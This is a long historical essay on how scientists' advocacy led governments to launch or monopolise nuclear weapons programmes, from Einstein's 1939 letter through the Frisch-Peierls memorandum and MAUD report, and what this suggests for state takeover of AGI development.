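# How scientists' advocacy has led governments to take over transformative technologies, and what that suggests for AGI

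## What it means for scientists to trigger a state takeover

Since 1939 scientists have several times persuaded a government to launch, run or monopolise a powerful technology. In the best-known case, physicists told British and American officials that an atomic bomb might be possible, and by 1946 US law barred private companies from owning fissionable material. Soviet and Indian physicists also pressed their leaders for atomic programmes, and a few American physicists later pressed presidents for the hydrogen bomb and for a laser that would destroy missiles in flight. Other researchers asked only for safety rules, or for the government to leave them alone. This history matters again because private companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some of their leaders and staff now go to governments much as the physicists did.

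Advocacy here means any attempt by researchers or developers to get a government to act on a technology, whether by letter, report, meeting, testimony or public appeal. A state takeover happens when a government gains the main say over how the technology is developed and used, even if it buys or seizes nothing.

### Why the bomb needed a state's money

In December 1938 the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons (uncharged particles from the core of the atom) and found that the uranium nucleus had split into two roughly equal pieces, a process called fission. Each split releases a great deal of energy and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material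 in which the reaction keeps going.

Natural uranium cannot be used to make a bomb. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. These two isotopes, or variants of the same element, behave identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by little more than one per cent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by repeatedly exploiting that small difference in weight. One method used a magnet to bend a stream of charged uranium atoms, so that the lighter ones landed apart from the heavier ones. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a single instrument of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. The critical mass is about 46 kilograms, so one machine would have needed more than a billion years to collect that much.

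Nobody knew the 46-kilogram figure at the time. Reed's (2025) *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* recounts that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham who wrote the first technical description of a nuclear weapon to reach high officials, put the figure at about 600 grams. They also told the British government that the cost of separation was "certainly not prohibitive", in the text that the Nuclear Museum reproduces. Fehner and Gosling's (2012) *The Manhattan Project* reports that the American project had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war and employed 130,000 people at its peak. According to the site figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, more than three-fifths of the spending through 1945 went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the enrichment plants stood. A second route used plutonium, an artificial element that reactors make from uranium-238.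 It avoided isotope separation but needed reactors on an industrial scale. Private foundations had paid for much of the early laboratory work, but it is hard to imagine a foundation or a company spending this much on unproven processes, in wartime, for a product that only a government could use.

The physicists' most practical reason for going to the state was that nobody else could pay, and that reason is much weaker for developers of AGI. The term means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reserves it for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. The organisations closest to it are frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Private capital pays for most of their work. In *Who will govern artificial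 intelligence?*, a doctoral thesis on the politics of strategic technologies, Jade Leung (2019) treats this as part of a general change in which global companies with commercial aims now drive technologies that government laboratories and defence-funded groups once drove. Governments are more likely to step in because of security, rivalry or fear of an accident than because AI developers need money.

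### Four degrees of state control

People who argue about whether a government "controls" a technology often mean different things by the word. Control can be divided into four degrees, and the American nuclear programme went through all of them in under seven years.

The lightest form of state involvement is funding, which leaves researchers to make nearly all the other decisions. The US government first spent money on uranium research in February 1940, when it gave $6,000 to support the chain-reaction experiments that Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were running at Columbia University.

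Under direction by contract or agreement, a company or university keeps its own staff and buildings while the state specifies the work. In the first half of 1942, the engineer in charge of supplies for the government programme arranged for two chemical firms, du Pont and Harshaw, to make uranium hexafluoride, the compound that several enrichment methods needed as feed. Both firms stayed private and made what the government ordered.

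In a state-run project, the government sets the goal, chooses the sites and commands the people in charge. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers took on the Manhattan Project in 1942 under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. University scientists designed the bomb and companies built many of the facilities, but Groves decided which production methods to pursue and where to build the facilities for them.

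A legal monopoly goes further, because the state forbids anyone else to do the same thing. Congress created one with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Department of Justice (1957) later described the result as a "strict Government monopoly", under which private industry could own neither fissionable material nor the facilities to produce it. The monopoly was narrower than that phrase suggests, since the text in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) provides for government control of the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material" but also for a programme to foster private research. Congress began to let companies back in from 1954, so a government can also return to a lesser degree of control.

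A state-run project is clearly a takeover, while funding alone is not. Contracts are harder to classify because the answer depends on who really makes the decisions. One workable threshold is that a takeover has occurred, and an AGI project is government-run, when the government makes at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. These decisions can't be counted precisely, and a government that buys most of a firm's output and writes its security rules may have the main say without any formal power over the firm. The Cairo Review's 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, treats outright seizure as "the outer edge of a broader continuum". Much of the argument about AI concerns soft nationalization, in which a government gains control of private firms through contracts, rules, security requirements or shareholdings without owning them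 outright.

### Launching a programme and nationalizing one

Strictly speaking, nationalization means that the state takes ownership of something private, as Britain did with its coal mines in 1947. Most of the historical cases that scientists helped bring about were instead launches, which create a programme that did not exist before. When Albert Einstein's letter about uranium reached President Franklin Roosevelt in October 1939, there was no bomb industry to take over, only some university laboratories funded mainly by private foundations. The Soviet and Indian atomic programmes also began without an existing industry to take over, while the hydrogen bomb and the X-ray laser came out of laboratories that already worked for the state. Even the 1946 atomic monopoly mostly confirmed the US government's control of plants it had paid for.

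The difference between launching a government project and nationalizing a company affects how far the historical record can guide anyone thinking about AI. A launch has few natural opponents at the start, because the scientists get money and nobody loses a company. An attempt to nationalize a frontier lab would immediately face opposition from owners, investors and lawyers, and the Cairo Review lists compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law among the questions it would raise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, names three options for the United States: nationalize the existing developers, create an independent government project, or form a public-private partnership. An independent project would formally be a launch, but it would probably have to draw its researchers and computing power from the companies, which would bring it closer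 to nationalization.

### Did the advocacy cause the takeover?

Scientists can easily get too much credit for state takeovers, because a scientist's letter makes a better story than the reorganisation of a committee. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace that popular histories of the bomb focus on individuals and their ideas, while scholarly histories look at the institutions that produced the bomb.

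To judge whether scientists triggered a state takeover, it helps to ask whether their advocacy came before the decision, whether it reached the people who made it, and whether the state would have acted at about the same time anyway.

Judging the timing of advocacy requires knowing which decision is at stake. Roosevelt agreed to have uranium looked into in October 1939. Two years later he told his science chief, Vannevar Bush, to move as fast as possible on research but to stop short of production. The commitment to build a bomb came only in 1942. Advocacy that persuaded the government to start funding research may have had no part in its later decision to run the project itself, so the test has to be applied to each step separately.

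Scientists can prompt government action without reaching the head of government. Frisch and Peierls gave their memorandum to the head of their physics department, who sent it to Henry Tizard, the chairman of a government committee on air warfare, and that was enough to start an official inquiry. By contrast, Szilard drafted a petition among the project's scientists in 1945 to prevent the use of the bomb against Japan, but it did not reach the decision makers in time. According to the Nuclear Museum, neither President Harry Truman nor Secretary of War Henry Stimson saw it before the attack on Hiroshima, so it could not have influenced them.

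An earlier effort of Szilard's passes both of these checks and still led nowhere. In 1934, more than four years before the discovery of fission, Szilard patented the idea of a neutron chain reaction in Britain and asked the authorities to keep the patent secret. In Wellerstein's reading, he hoped that military reviewers would be interested enough to fund experiments, but they did not fund any. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, summarises a longer study by Grace. The summary is less definite about whether Szilard wanted secrecy or attention, but finds that the patent achieved neither. Wellerstein thinks the reviewers had a good reason, because Szilard's scheme required a nuclear reaction that nobody had observed, and the elements he proposed to test began at the wrong end of the periodic table. Szilard's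 foresight was not enough to move officials, whereas the advocates who later succeeded could usually offer something closer to a feasibility estimate, a technical report concluding that a device could be built and estimating the material, cost and time required.

The third question is what would have happened if the scientists had kept quiet, and no one can answer it with certainty. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, calls history a chaotic system in which one cannot change a single variable and know the outcome. But we can look at whether another office was already working on the problem, whether other people were carrying the same message, and whether the government moved when the message arrived or only when a war broke out. Discoveries often have a second discoverer close behind. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, wrote after the war that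 his colleague Philip Abelson had been about to discover fission, and that American physicists would have found it within weeks if the Germans had kept their result to themselves.

Historians disagree about how much the Einstein letter mattered by this standard. Wellerstein doubts that its absence would have changed much, while *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* sets out the argument that without it there would have been no bomb by mid-1945. The dispute depends heavily on what counts as "at about the same time." Advocacy can matter a great deal even if it changes only the date. A one-year delay is small in the history of physics, but an American bomb in the summer of 1946 would very likely have come after the war with Japan ended.

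AI may differ most from the bomb in whether the state would take over without scientists' advocacy. Leung predicted in 2019 that AI researchers would lose political influence while the state became more willing and able to control the technology. If that is right, a government might well take over AGI development after its developers had asked it to, but for reasons that had little to do with their request.

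### Who asks, and for what

Some advocates warn a government that something dangerous is possible and that an enemy may get there first, as Frisch and Peierls did in 1940 when they feared that German scientists were thinking along the same lines. Others promise a weapon or a national advantage. Lawrence campaigned in early 1941 for faster uranium research and proposed converting his own equipment to do it, and colleagues passed his optimism on to Bush. Still others ask for rules or restraint, as Szilard did in his petition. Bush did so too in September 1945, when he advised Truman to seek international collaboration, arguing that the alternative was "a secret arms race on atomic energy".

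These roles overlap, often within one document. A scientist who warns that a rival could build a weapon also tells their own government that it could build one. Frisch and Peierls called their bomb "practically irresistible" and added that the likely deaths of civilians might make it unsuitable for use by Britain. An official could find a warning, a promise and a plea for restraint in their memorandum and act on whichever was useful at the time. Scientists also change roles. Szilard worked to get the American government interested in 1939 and to hold it back in 1945, and was much more successful the first time.

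Arguments for AI safety have also been mixed with arguments for national advantage. The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic for conflating the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. The criticism has some merit, because a government can accept the claim about China, fund a race, and postpone safety governance.

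The table below lists the main cases since 1939 in order of date. The last column gives the highest degree of state control that followed, though the scientists' advocacy did not necessarily cause it. The scientist's influence is especially uncertain in the Soviet case, because spies were also sending Moscow news of the British and American work.

| Year | Advocate | Person persuaded | What the state did | Degree of control reached |
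|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard | President Franklin Roosevelt | Set up a uranium committee and made small grants | Funding |
| 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls | Henry Tizard, British defence science adviser | Convened a committee, then began a bomb programme | State-run project |
| 1941 | British scientists, then Vannevar Bush | Bush, then Roosevelt | Sped up research, gave the project to the Army in 1942 | State-run project; legal monopoly from 1946 |
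| 1942 | Georgy Flyorov, Soviet physicist | Joseph Stalin (uncertain) | Restarted uranium research and set up a bomb laboratory | State-run project |
| 1948 | Homi Bhabha, Indian physicist | Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru | Passed an atomic energy law and put Bhabha in charge | Legal monopoly |
| 1949–50 | Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence | President Harry Truman | Ordered work on the hydrogen bomb | State-run project within the existing monopoly |
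| 1974–76 | Paul Berg and other molecular biologists | US National Institutes of Health | Attached safety rules to grants for gene-splicing research | Funding, with conditions |
| 1976–2000 | Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and other cryptographers | No single official | Restricted exports of strong encryption, then relaxed the limits | No takeover |
| 1982–83 | Edward Teller | President Ronald Reagan | Announced a missile-defence programme and funded X-ray laser work | State-run project |

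## From a warning letter to a state programme: the atomic bomb in Britain and the United States

Physicists approached the US government about fission months before Einstein did, but got no support. In March 1939 George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia University, telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Enrico Fermi to brief its officers. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the US government released in 1945, reports that the Navy expressed interest and asked Columbia to keep in touch. Szilard asked the Navy for money in July and learned that it had almost no way to pay for such research. The physicists had a promising laboratory result, but no one in Washington was responsible for acting on it.

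### What Einstein asked for

In early July 1939 Szilard calculated that uranium embedded in graphite, a form of carbon that slows neutrons down, had a good chance of sustaining a chain reaction. He and Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian and a physicist at Princeton, began to worry that Germany would buy uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they drove to the cabin on Long Island where he was staying to ask him to write to her.

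In his recollections, published as *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), Szilard describes how the plan changed. Einstein preferred to write to a Belgian cabinet minister he knew, and Wigner wanted to give the State Department a chance to object. Then another refugee sent Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs advised him to go straight to the White House and offered to deliver a letter himself. Szilard drafted a long version and a short one because he did not know how long a letter the president would read. Einstein chose the long one, dated 2 August.

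The Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005) reproduces the full text of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certain in the near future, while bombs were conceivable but "much less certain". A bomb carried into a port by boat might destroy the port, but it could well be too heavy for an aircraft. His requests were modest. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep in contact with the physicists. This person would brief government departments, recommend action on the supply of uranium ore, and speed up the experiments by finding private donors and industrial laboratories willing to help. Einstein ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

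He did not ask for a weapons programme, a government laboratory or any role for the Army, and he only hinted at public money. He gave no quantity of uranium, cost or date, because nobody had worked them out. *Memorandum of Leo Szilard* (Szilard, 1939), the technical note sent with the letter, left open whether a chain reaction could run on fast neutrons, which Szilard thought would make a bomb easy to build. Its most concrete proposal was again about ore. The government should ship a large stock from Belgium or the Congo, perhaps as a token reparation payment, and could explain the purchase by the ore's radium content to avoid mentioning uranium.

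### A committee and $6,000

Sachs held on to the letter for nearly two months, during which Germany invaded Poland. Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller had just agreed to give him two more weeks when he saw Roosevelt on 11 October. In the Nuclear Museum's account, Roosevelt remarked that Sachs wanted to make sure "the Nazis don't blow us up" and told his aide that this required action. Eight days later, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board to investigate (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, and the other two members came from the Army and the Navy.

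The physicists did not plan to ask for money at the first meeting, on 21 October. Szilard wanted only "the blessing of the government", which he could then take to private foundations. But Teller passed on a colleague's opinion about how much it would be sensible to spend, and the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed. Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that would follow. Adamson then lectured them that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner replied politely that if this was so, perhaps someone should look again at the Army's budget, and Adamson told them they could have their money.

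Szilard had asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company five days earlier to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, but its director of research objected that this meant gambling with the stockholders' money. Szilard had still not decided whether industry or government ought to develop the chain reaction. Private money could still fund work on this scale, since a friend had lent him $2,000 that spring to rent radium for an experiment. But a company wanted to hear about practical applications, and Szilard could not name any.

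Briggs's committee reported to Roosevelt on 1 November. It mentioned both atomic power and an atomic bomb, and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. A few days before, Szilard had told Briggs in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939) that a full test might need about 100 tons of graphite. The $6,000 did not come through until February 1940. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States experimented on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and spring 1940. Fermi saw no point in starting before the graphite arrived, so he worked on cosmic rays. Briggs contributed to the delay because, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Lyman Briggs*, he was in poor health and had difficulty securing funds.

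In February 1940 Szilard tried something closer to blackmail. He wrote a paper describing how to set up a chain reaction in graphite and uranium and sent it to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. He and Einstein agreed to let the government know that the paper would appear unless officials asked him to hold it back and were willing to act. In his letter of 7 March, reproduced in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), Einstein first reported that secret uranium research in Germany had spread to a second institute, then mentioned that Szilard's work "will appear in print" unless it was held up. The threat was weaker than it looked, because the journal's publisher, the American Institute of Physics (1940), had already promised Szilard in writing to keep the manuscript until he released it.

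The threat led to another meeting at the end of April. Briggs first planned to exclude Szilard and Fermi because he considered the subject secret. The members thought the work should go faster but made no definite recommendation, since Columbia would soon know how many neutrons graphite absorbs. The result was encouraging, and in May Sachs urged Roosevelt to give more money and set up a non-profit body to run the work outside government institutions.

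Briggs, an official without authority handling a risky proposal, appointed the active physicists to a technical subcommittee, which met to discuss spending around half a million dollars. Szilard recalled that the chairman opened the meeting by announcing that he would dissolve the group as soon as the session ended. The chairman explained that if the chain reaction failed, Congress might investigate, and it would be awkward if the advice had come from people who were not American citizens of long standing. Neither Fermi nor Szilard was a citizen. Szilard said that the dissolution brought American uranium work to a standstill for six months.

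In June 1940 Roosevelt put the committee under a new agency for military research, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), chaired by Vannevar Bush. Its first uranium contract, for $40,000, went to Columbia that November, more than a year after Sachs's visit to the White House. Until then, Smyth reports, the government had spent only about $3,200 on graphite and cadmium. By November 1941 it had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while the NDRC's radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

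### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Before 1940, most physicists who thought about a bomb imagined a large amount of ordinary uranium mixed with a light material to slow the neutrons. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* explained that such a device would release little more energy than ordinary explosive. A slowed neutron needs about a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, and in that time the uranium would heat up, burst its container and expand until the neutrons escaped. Frisch had asked Peierls what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940) argued that fast neutrons would cause fission there without being slowed, and that their number would multiply by about 2.7 every four billionths of a second, so much of the energy would be released before the metal flew apart.

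They could also estimate how big the lump had to be. The calculation starts from the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus:

λ = 1 / (n × σ)

Here n is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σ is the fission cross-section, the effective target area of each nucleus for a neutron. Nobody had measured σ for fast neutrons in uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls assumed 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which gave a mean free path of 2.6 centimetres. With 2.3 new neutrons from each fission, they calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

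The true critical mass, 46 kilograms, is about 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Reed traces the error to the cross-section, which they had set too high. The critical radius varies inversely with the cross-section, and the mass with the cube of the radius, so doubling the cross-section makes the estimated mass eight times too small. Their radius was wrong only by a factor of about four. In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed still judges the analysis "fundamentally sound", which seems fair, since the mechanism they described does work.

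But the estimate of the critical mass mattered to anyone deciding whether to fund a bomb. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separating tubes would yield 100 grams of fairly pure uranium-235 a day, enough for their proposed one-kilogram bomb in ten days. Producing the true critical mass would take 460 days. They named the critical size as the one uncertain point and warned that a larger one would make the job harder. To settle it, they proposed separating a small amount of the isotope straight away. This gave the government a cheap next step, which Einstein's letter had not done so clearly.

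Frisch and Peierls also argued that no shelter could protect people against such a bomb, so if Germany built one, Britain's only effective reply would be to have its own. Because separating the uranium would take months, Britain could not wait to start until Germany had the weapon. They admitted they had no evidence of a German bomb project, but their reasoning did not depend on any.

George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London, convened a committee at Tizard's request, and James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, joined it. Officials barred Frisch and Peierls from membership because they were refugees. Thomson got round the rule by taking them on as consultants, around the time Briggs's subcommittee was breaking up over its members' nationality.

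### The MAUD report

Thomson's group, code-named MAUD, wrote that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief". Its report of July 1941, which the Nuclear Museum's *MAUD Committee Report* (1941) reproduces in part, concluded that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant producing a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million, or roughly $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. The chemical company ICI estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The bomb, including the gun that would fire its two halves together, would weigh about a ton, light enough for a bomber to carry.

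The committee acknowledged the main difficulty, that nobody could test the idea on a small scale. Even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money, so ministers would have to commit themselves based on calculations and a few laboratory measurements.

| | Einstein, August 1939 | Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | MAUD committee, July 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
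| Material | "A large mass of uranium" | About 1 kg of uranium-235, critical mass 600 g | About 11 kg of uranium-235 | Critical mass about 46 kg |
| Effect | Might destroy a port | About 1,000 tons of dynamite | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 15,000 tons at Hiroshima |
| Delivery | By boat, perhaps too heavy for aircraft | Not discussed in detail | By bomber | By bomber |
| Cost | None given | "Certainly not prohibitive" | £5 million for the plant | About $2 billion for the whole American project |
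| Date | None given | Several months to separate the material, at best | Material by the end of 1943 | First test in July 1945 |

The MAUD figures were wrong too, and the errors in material, cost and time all made the bomb look easier to build than it was. The American enrichment plants alone cost more than $1 billion. It is unclear whether any government would have agreed in 1941 to a $2 billion project that could deliver nothing before the summer of 1945. Perhaps the estimate had to be both specific enough to act on and too optimistic for a government to approve the project.

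### Bush takes the figures to Roosevelt

Bush had asked the US National Academy of Sciences for advice in the spring of 1941. Its first report led the NDRC to approve $267,000 in July, but its second disappointed Bush. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, a draft of the British report arrived from London within days of the second Academy report and helped the American effort "turn the corner".

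Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham who had passed on the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, probably helped the American programme by stirring up people whom Bush listened to. He flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why nobody had replied to the British. The Nuclear Museum recounts how he discovered that Briggs, an "inarticulate and unimpressive man", had locked the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant went to see Lawrence at Berkeley, and through him the message reached Bush. Popular accounts credit Oliphant with waking the Americans up, but he cannot have been the first to tell Bush about the British conclusions, because Bush had already seen a draft. In September Lawrence discussed the bomb in Chicago with the physicist Arthur Compton and with James Conant, the Harvard president who worked closely with Bush, and they agreed that the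 programme needed a push.

Without waiting for the third Academy report, Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October, six days after Thomson had handed Conant the official British text. He covered the British findings, the likely cost and duration, and the uncertainty of all these. Roosevelt agreed to enlarge the work, reorganise it, pay for it from a special source and exchange information fully with the British. He limited discussion of policy to himself, Wallace, Bush, Conant, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff. Fehner and Gosling record that he also let Bush explore construction needs with the Army, but was not yet willing to approve production.

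The Academy committee delivered its third report on 6 November 1941 and agreed that a bomb was feasible, though its estimates were more cautious than the British ones. Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Conant announced an "all out" effort to the project's scientists on 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. According to the Nuclear Museum, Bush had already begun work by the time the president replied on 19 January 1942.

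The expected cost then grew quickly. In mid-December Bush estimated that the next stage, including pilot plants, would cost four or five million dollars, and said that the Army should take over once full-scale construction began. By May 1942, Smyth reports, Conant counted five methods of making uranium-235 or plutonium that seemed about equally likely to succeed, and estimated that taking them all to production would commit the government to $500 million. He wanted to keep all five, because dropping the wrong one might cause a serious delay and he feared that the Germans were ahead. Roosevelt approved the plan on 17 June. The Army's engineers were the obvious choice to build the plants, and Fehner and Gosling add that the need for secrecy was another reason to involve the armed forces. Groves took charge of the Army's side on 17 September, and the Army took over the remaining research contracts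 in May 1943.

A December 1942 report to Roosevelt, held by the National Security Archive, estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million, of which only $85 million was available so far. Roosevelt approved the full effort on 28 December based on that estimate, but the final cost was about $2 billion, five times as much. By then the government had sites, contracts and an Army district, and officials could point to what they had already spent each time they asked for more money.

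### Why the estimate succeeded where the letter had not

Roosevelt had known about atomic bombs for two years when Bush came to see him in October 1941. In 1939 Sachs had told him that such a bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt sensibly asked for the idea to be investigated, which was roughly what Einstein had requested. Bush brought estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need, what the factory would cost, and when the bomb might be ready, possibly before the war ended. A president could not judge the physics, but he could decide whether a weapon was worth that much money by that date. Conant argued in 1942 that if atomic bombs would be decisive, there was virtually no limit to what the country should spend on them.

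The source of the estimate mattered as well. The Department of Energy attributes the MAUD report's influence to its authors' high standing with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt. Frisch and Peierls had set out most of the essential physics more than a year earlier, and their memorandum also reached Washington, but the Nuclear Museum says that nobody circulated it among American physicists. The MAUD papers also went uncirculated while Briggs had them. A good estimate had no effect until it reached someone with contracts to award and access to the president, and Briggs had few contracts and little access.

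Better physics and a worsening war must explain some of the difference in the US government's response to the letter and the estimate, which were two years apart. Nobody could have written the MAUD report in 1939, when physicists had not yet confirmed which isotope was responsible for fission by slow neutrons, and by late 1941 the war had come much closer to the United States. Britain offers a partial check on this explanation. Aidinoff and Kaiser write in *We've Been Here Before* that British physicists were already urging their government in April 1939 to secure Congo ore for a weapons project. Some uranium research followed, but a warning and six months of war were not enough to start the wartime programme, which Reed dates to the memorandum.

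*Are you really in a race?* warns that AI experts may one day produce their own equivalent of the Einstein letter. If the bomb is any guide, governments would probably respond to a public letter by setting up a committee, and would be far more likely to start a state project if they received a costed plan from a body that officials already trust.

### Would there have been a bomb without the letter?

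The Nuclear Museum has "no doubt" that the letter was vital, and the US National Archives, on its page for Einstein's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939), notes that the letter is credited with launching what became the Manhattan Project. The best argument for this view is that the letter led to a government uranium committee, which Bush took over in 1940 along with its files and its contacts at Columbia. The letter also led to funding for the graphite measurements that made a reactor look likely, and reactors later produced the plutonium for one of the two bombs dropped on Japan.

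However, the government could very probably have found the $3,200 without the letter, and Bush's agency would very probably not have ignored fission in 1940, when several American laboratories were working on it. The letter may even have delayed the work. The Columbia group had wanted official approval so that it could raise private money, but instead it spent months waiting for a small grant. *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944) complains that administrators had "crippled" the work from the start and presumably thrown away an early American lead. Szilard was an interested party and often impatient, but the gap in the experiments is real.

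According to *Are you really in a race?*, the United States would not have made such an effort if many scientists had not pressed for it and volunteered, and these scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The first claim is plausible, because a peacetime Congress would have found the cost much harder to justify. The decade is a guess, and probably too high, because rivalry with the Soviet Union would have given the government a new reason to pay within a few years. The essay's timeline also describes the letter as a call for a Manhattan Project, which the letter's text does not support.

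Other events explain the American bomb better than the letter does. Aidinoff and Kaiser find that scientists in at least five countries had raised fission weapons with their governments in 1939. Official attention was therefore coming almost everywhere, but of those countries only the United States built a bomb during the war. Its leaders' belief in the project, which set it apart, came later, and Fehner and Gosling describe that belief as "born of the MAUD report". The Academy committee reached a similar conclusion in November 1941 without seeing the British report, which suggests that the Americans would have reached it on their own. But Bush and Conant ordered that study partly because they had heard how optimistic the British were, so without MAUD the bomb might have come some months later, perhaps too late for the war with Japan.

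Bush and Roosevelt had decided to speed up the work before Pearl Harbor, but the attack helps to explain the project's scale. In October 1941 Roosevelt was still withholding permission for production, and the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* says that finding the money became much simpler once the country was at war. According to the Department of Energy, "no single decision created" the project, and its essential pieces were in place by 19 January 1942. That was six weeks after Pearl Harbor, so it is not evidence of what the government would have done in peacetime.

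The bomb programme is hardest to imagine without Bush. He took the British figures to the president before his own reviewers had finished, began reorganising the work before he had a written answer, and proposed handing construction to the Army. He was an engineer arguing for a technology, so his part counts as advocacy, though he did it from inside the government. The MAUD committee noted in 1941 that American work was mostly directed at producing energy, not a bomb. Frisch and Peierls's idea of a bomb using a few kilograms of pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons changed this and gave Bush a case to make. If any one document brought the bomb forward, it was probably their memorandum, not Einstein's letter.

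## Fear of a rival country, and how often the race was real

Frisch and Peierls had argued that Britain needed a bomb in case Germany was building one, and such an argument can persuade a minister whether or not the rival is really building one. An expensive, unproven weapon ordinarily competes for money with aircraft and ships, and in wartime it usually loses. But a minister who thinks the enemy may get it first weighs its cost against the danger of defeat. The minister also has a deadline, and so a reason to fund several methods at once, as Conant wanted to do in 1942 because he feared that the Germans were ahead.

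A perceived race can turn a technical possibility into a state priority. Historians have since learned a good deal about what rival countries were actually doing.

### Szilard tries to keep fission quiet

Months before he went to Einstein, Szilard tried to counter the German danger by persuading physicists not to publish. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the campaign from private papers and interviews. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the fission work in Paris, that if fission released more than one neutron, bombs might follow, and physicists might have to keep their results to themselves. Fermi's answer to the same idea was "Nuts!" Szilard and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely chain reaction, while Szilard thought it safer to assume that the reaction would work.

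By mid-March the Paris and Columbia groups had each found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends then sent telegrams proposing a pact. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them, and manuscripts would circulate only among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its work, and even Fermi went along.

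The French physicists refused to keep their results secret. Szilard had promised in his letter to cable if anyone decided on secrecy, and when no cable came for weeks, they assumed he had dropped the idea. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the pact, and they doubted that everyone would keep it. They also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and a muddled American press release led them to think the news was already out. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, compared with a true figure of about 2.5.

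That paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain it led Thomson to warn his government. In Germany it prompted Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, to write to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote separately to the War Office. Weart thinks it may also have prompted appeals by Soviet physicists. He calls the failure of the pact disastrous, which is probably too strong. German chemists had discovered fission, and a German laboratory would surely have counted the neutrons before long, so keeping the pact might have gained some months.

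### Germany: a warning, but no programme

Harteck was a physical chemist who also advised the army, and Groth was his assistant. In April 1939 they told the War Office that nuclear physics would probably make it possible to produce an explosive far more powerful than any in use. They said the first country to use it would have an "unsurpassable advantage", as quoted by the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Their claim about weapons was more definite than the one Einstein made to Roosevelt four months later. But the warning may also have been a way to get funding. Harteck explained in 1967 that pure science got no support in Germany at the time and that the War Office had money.

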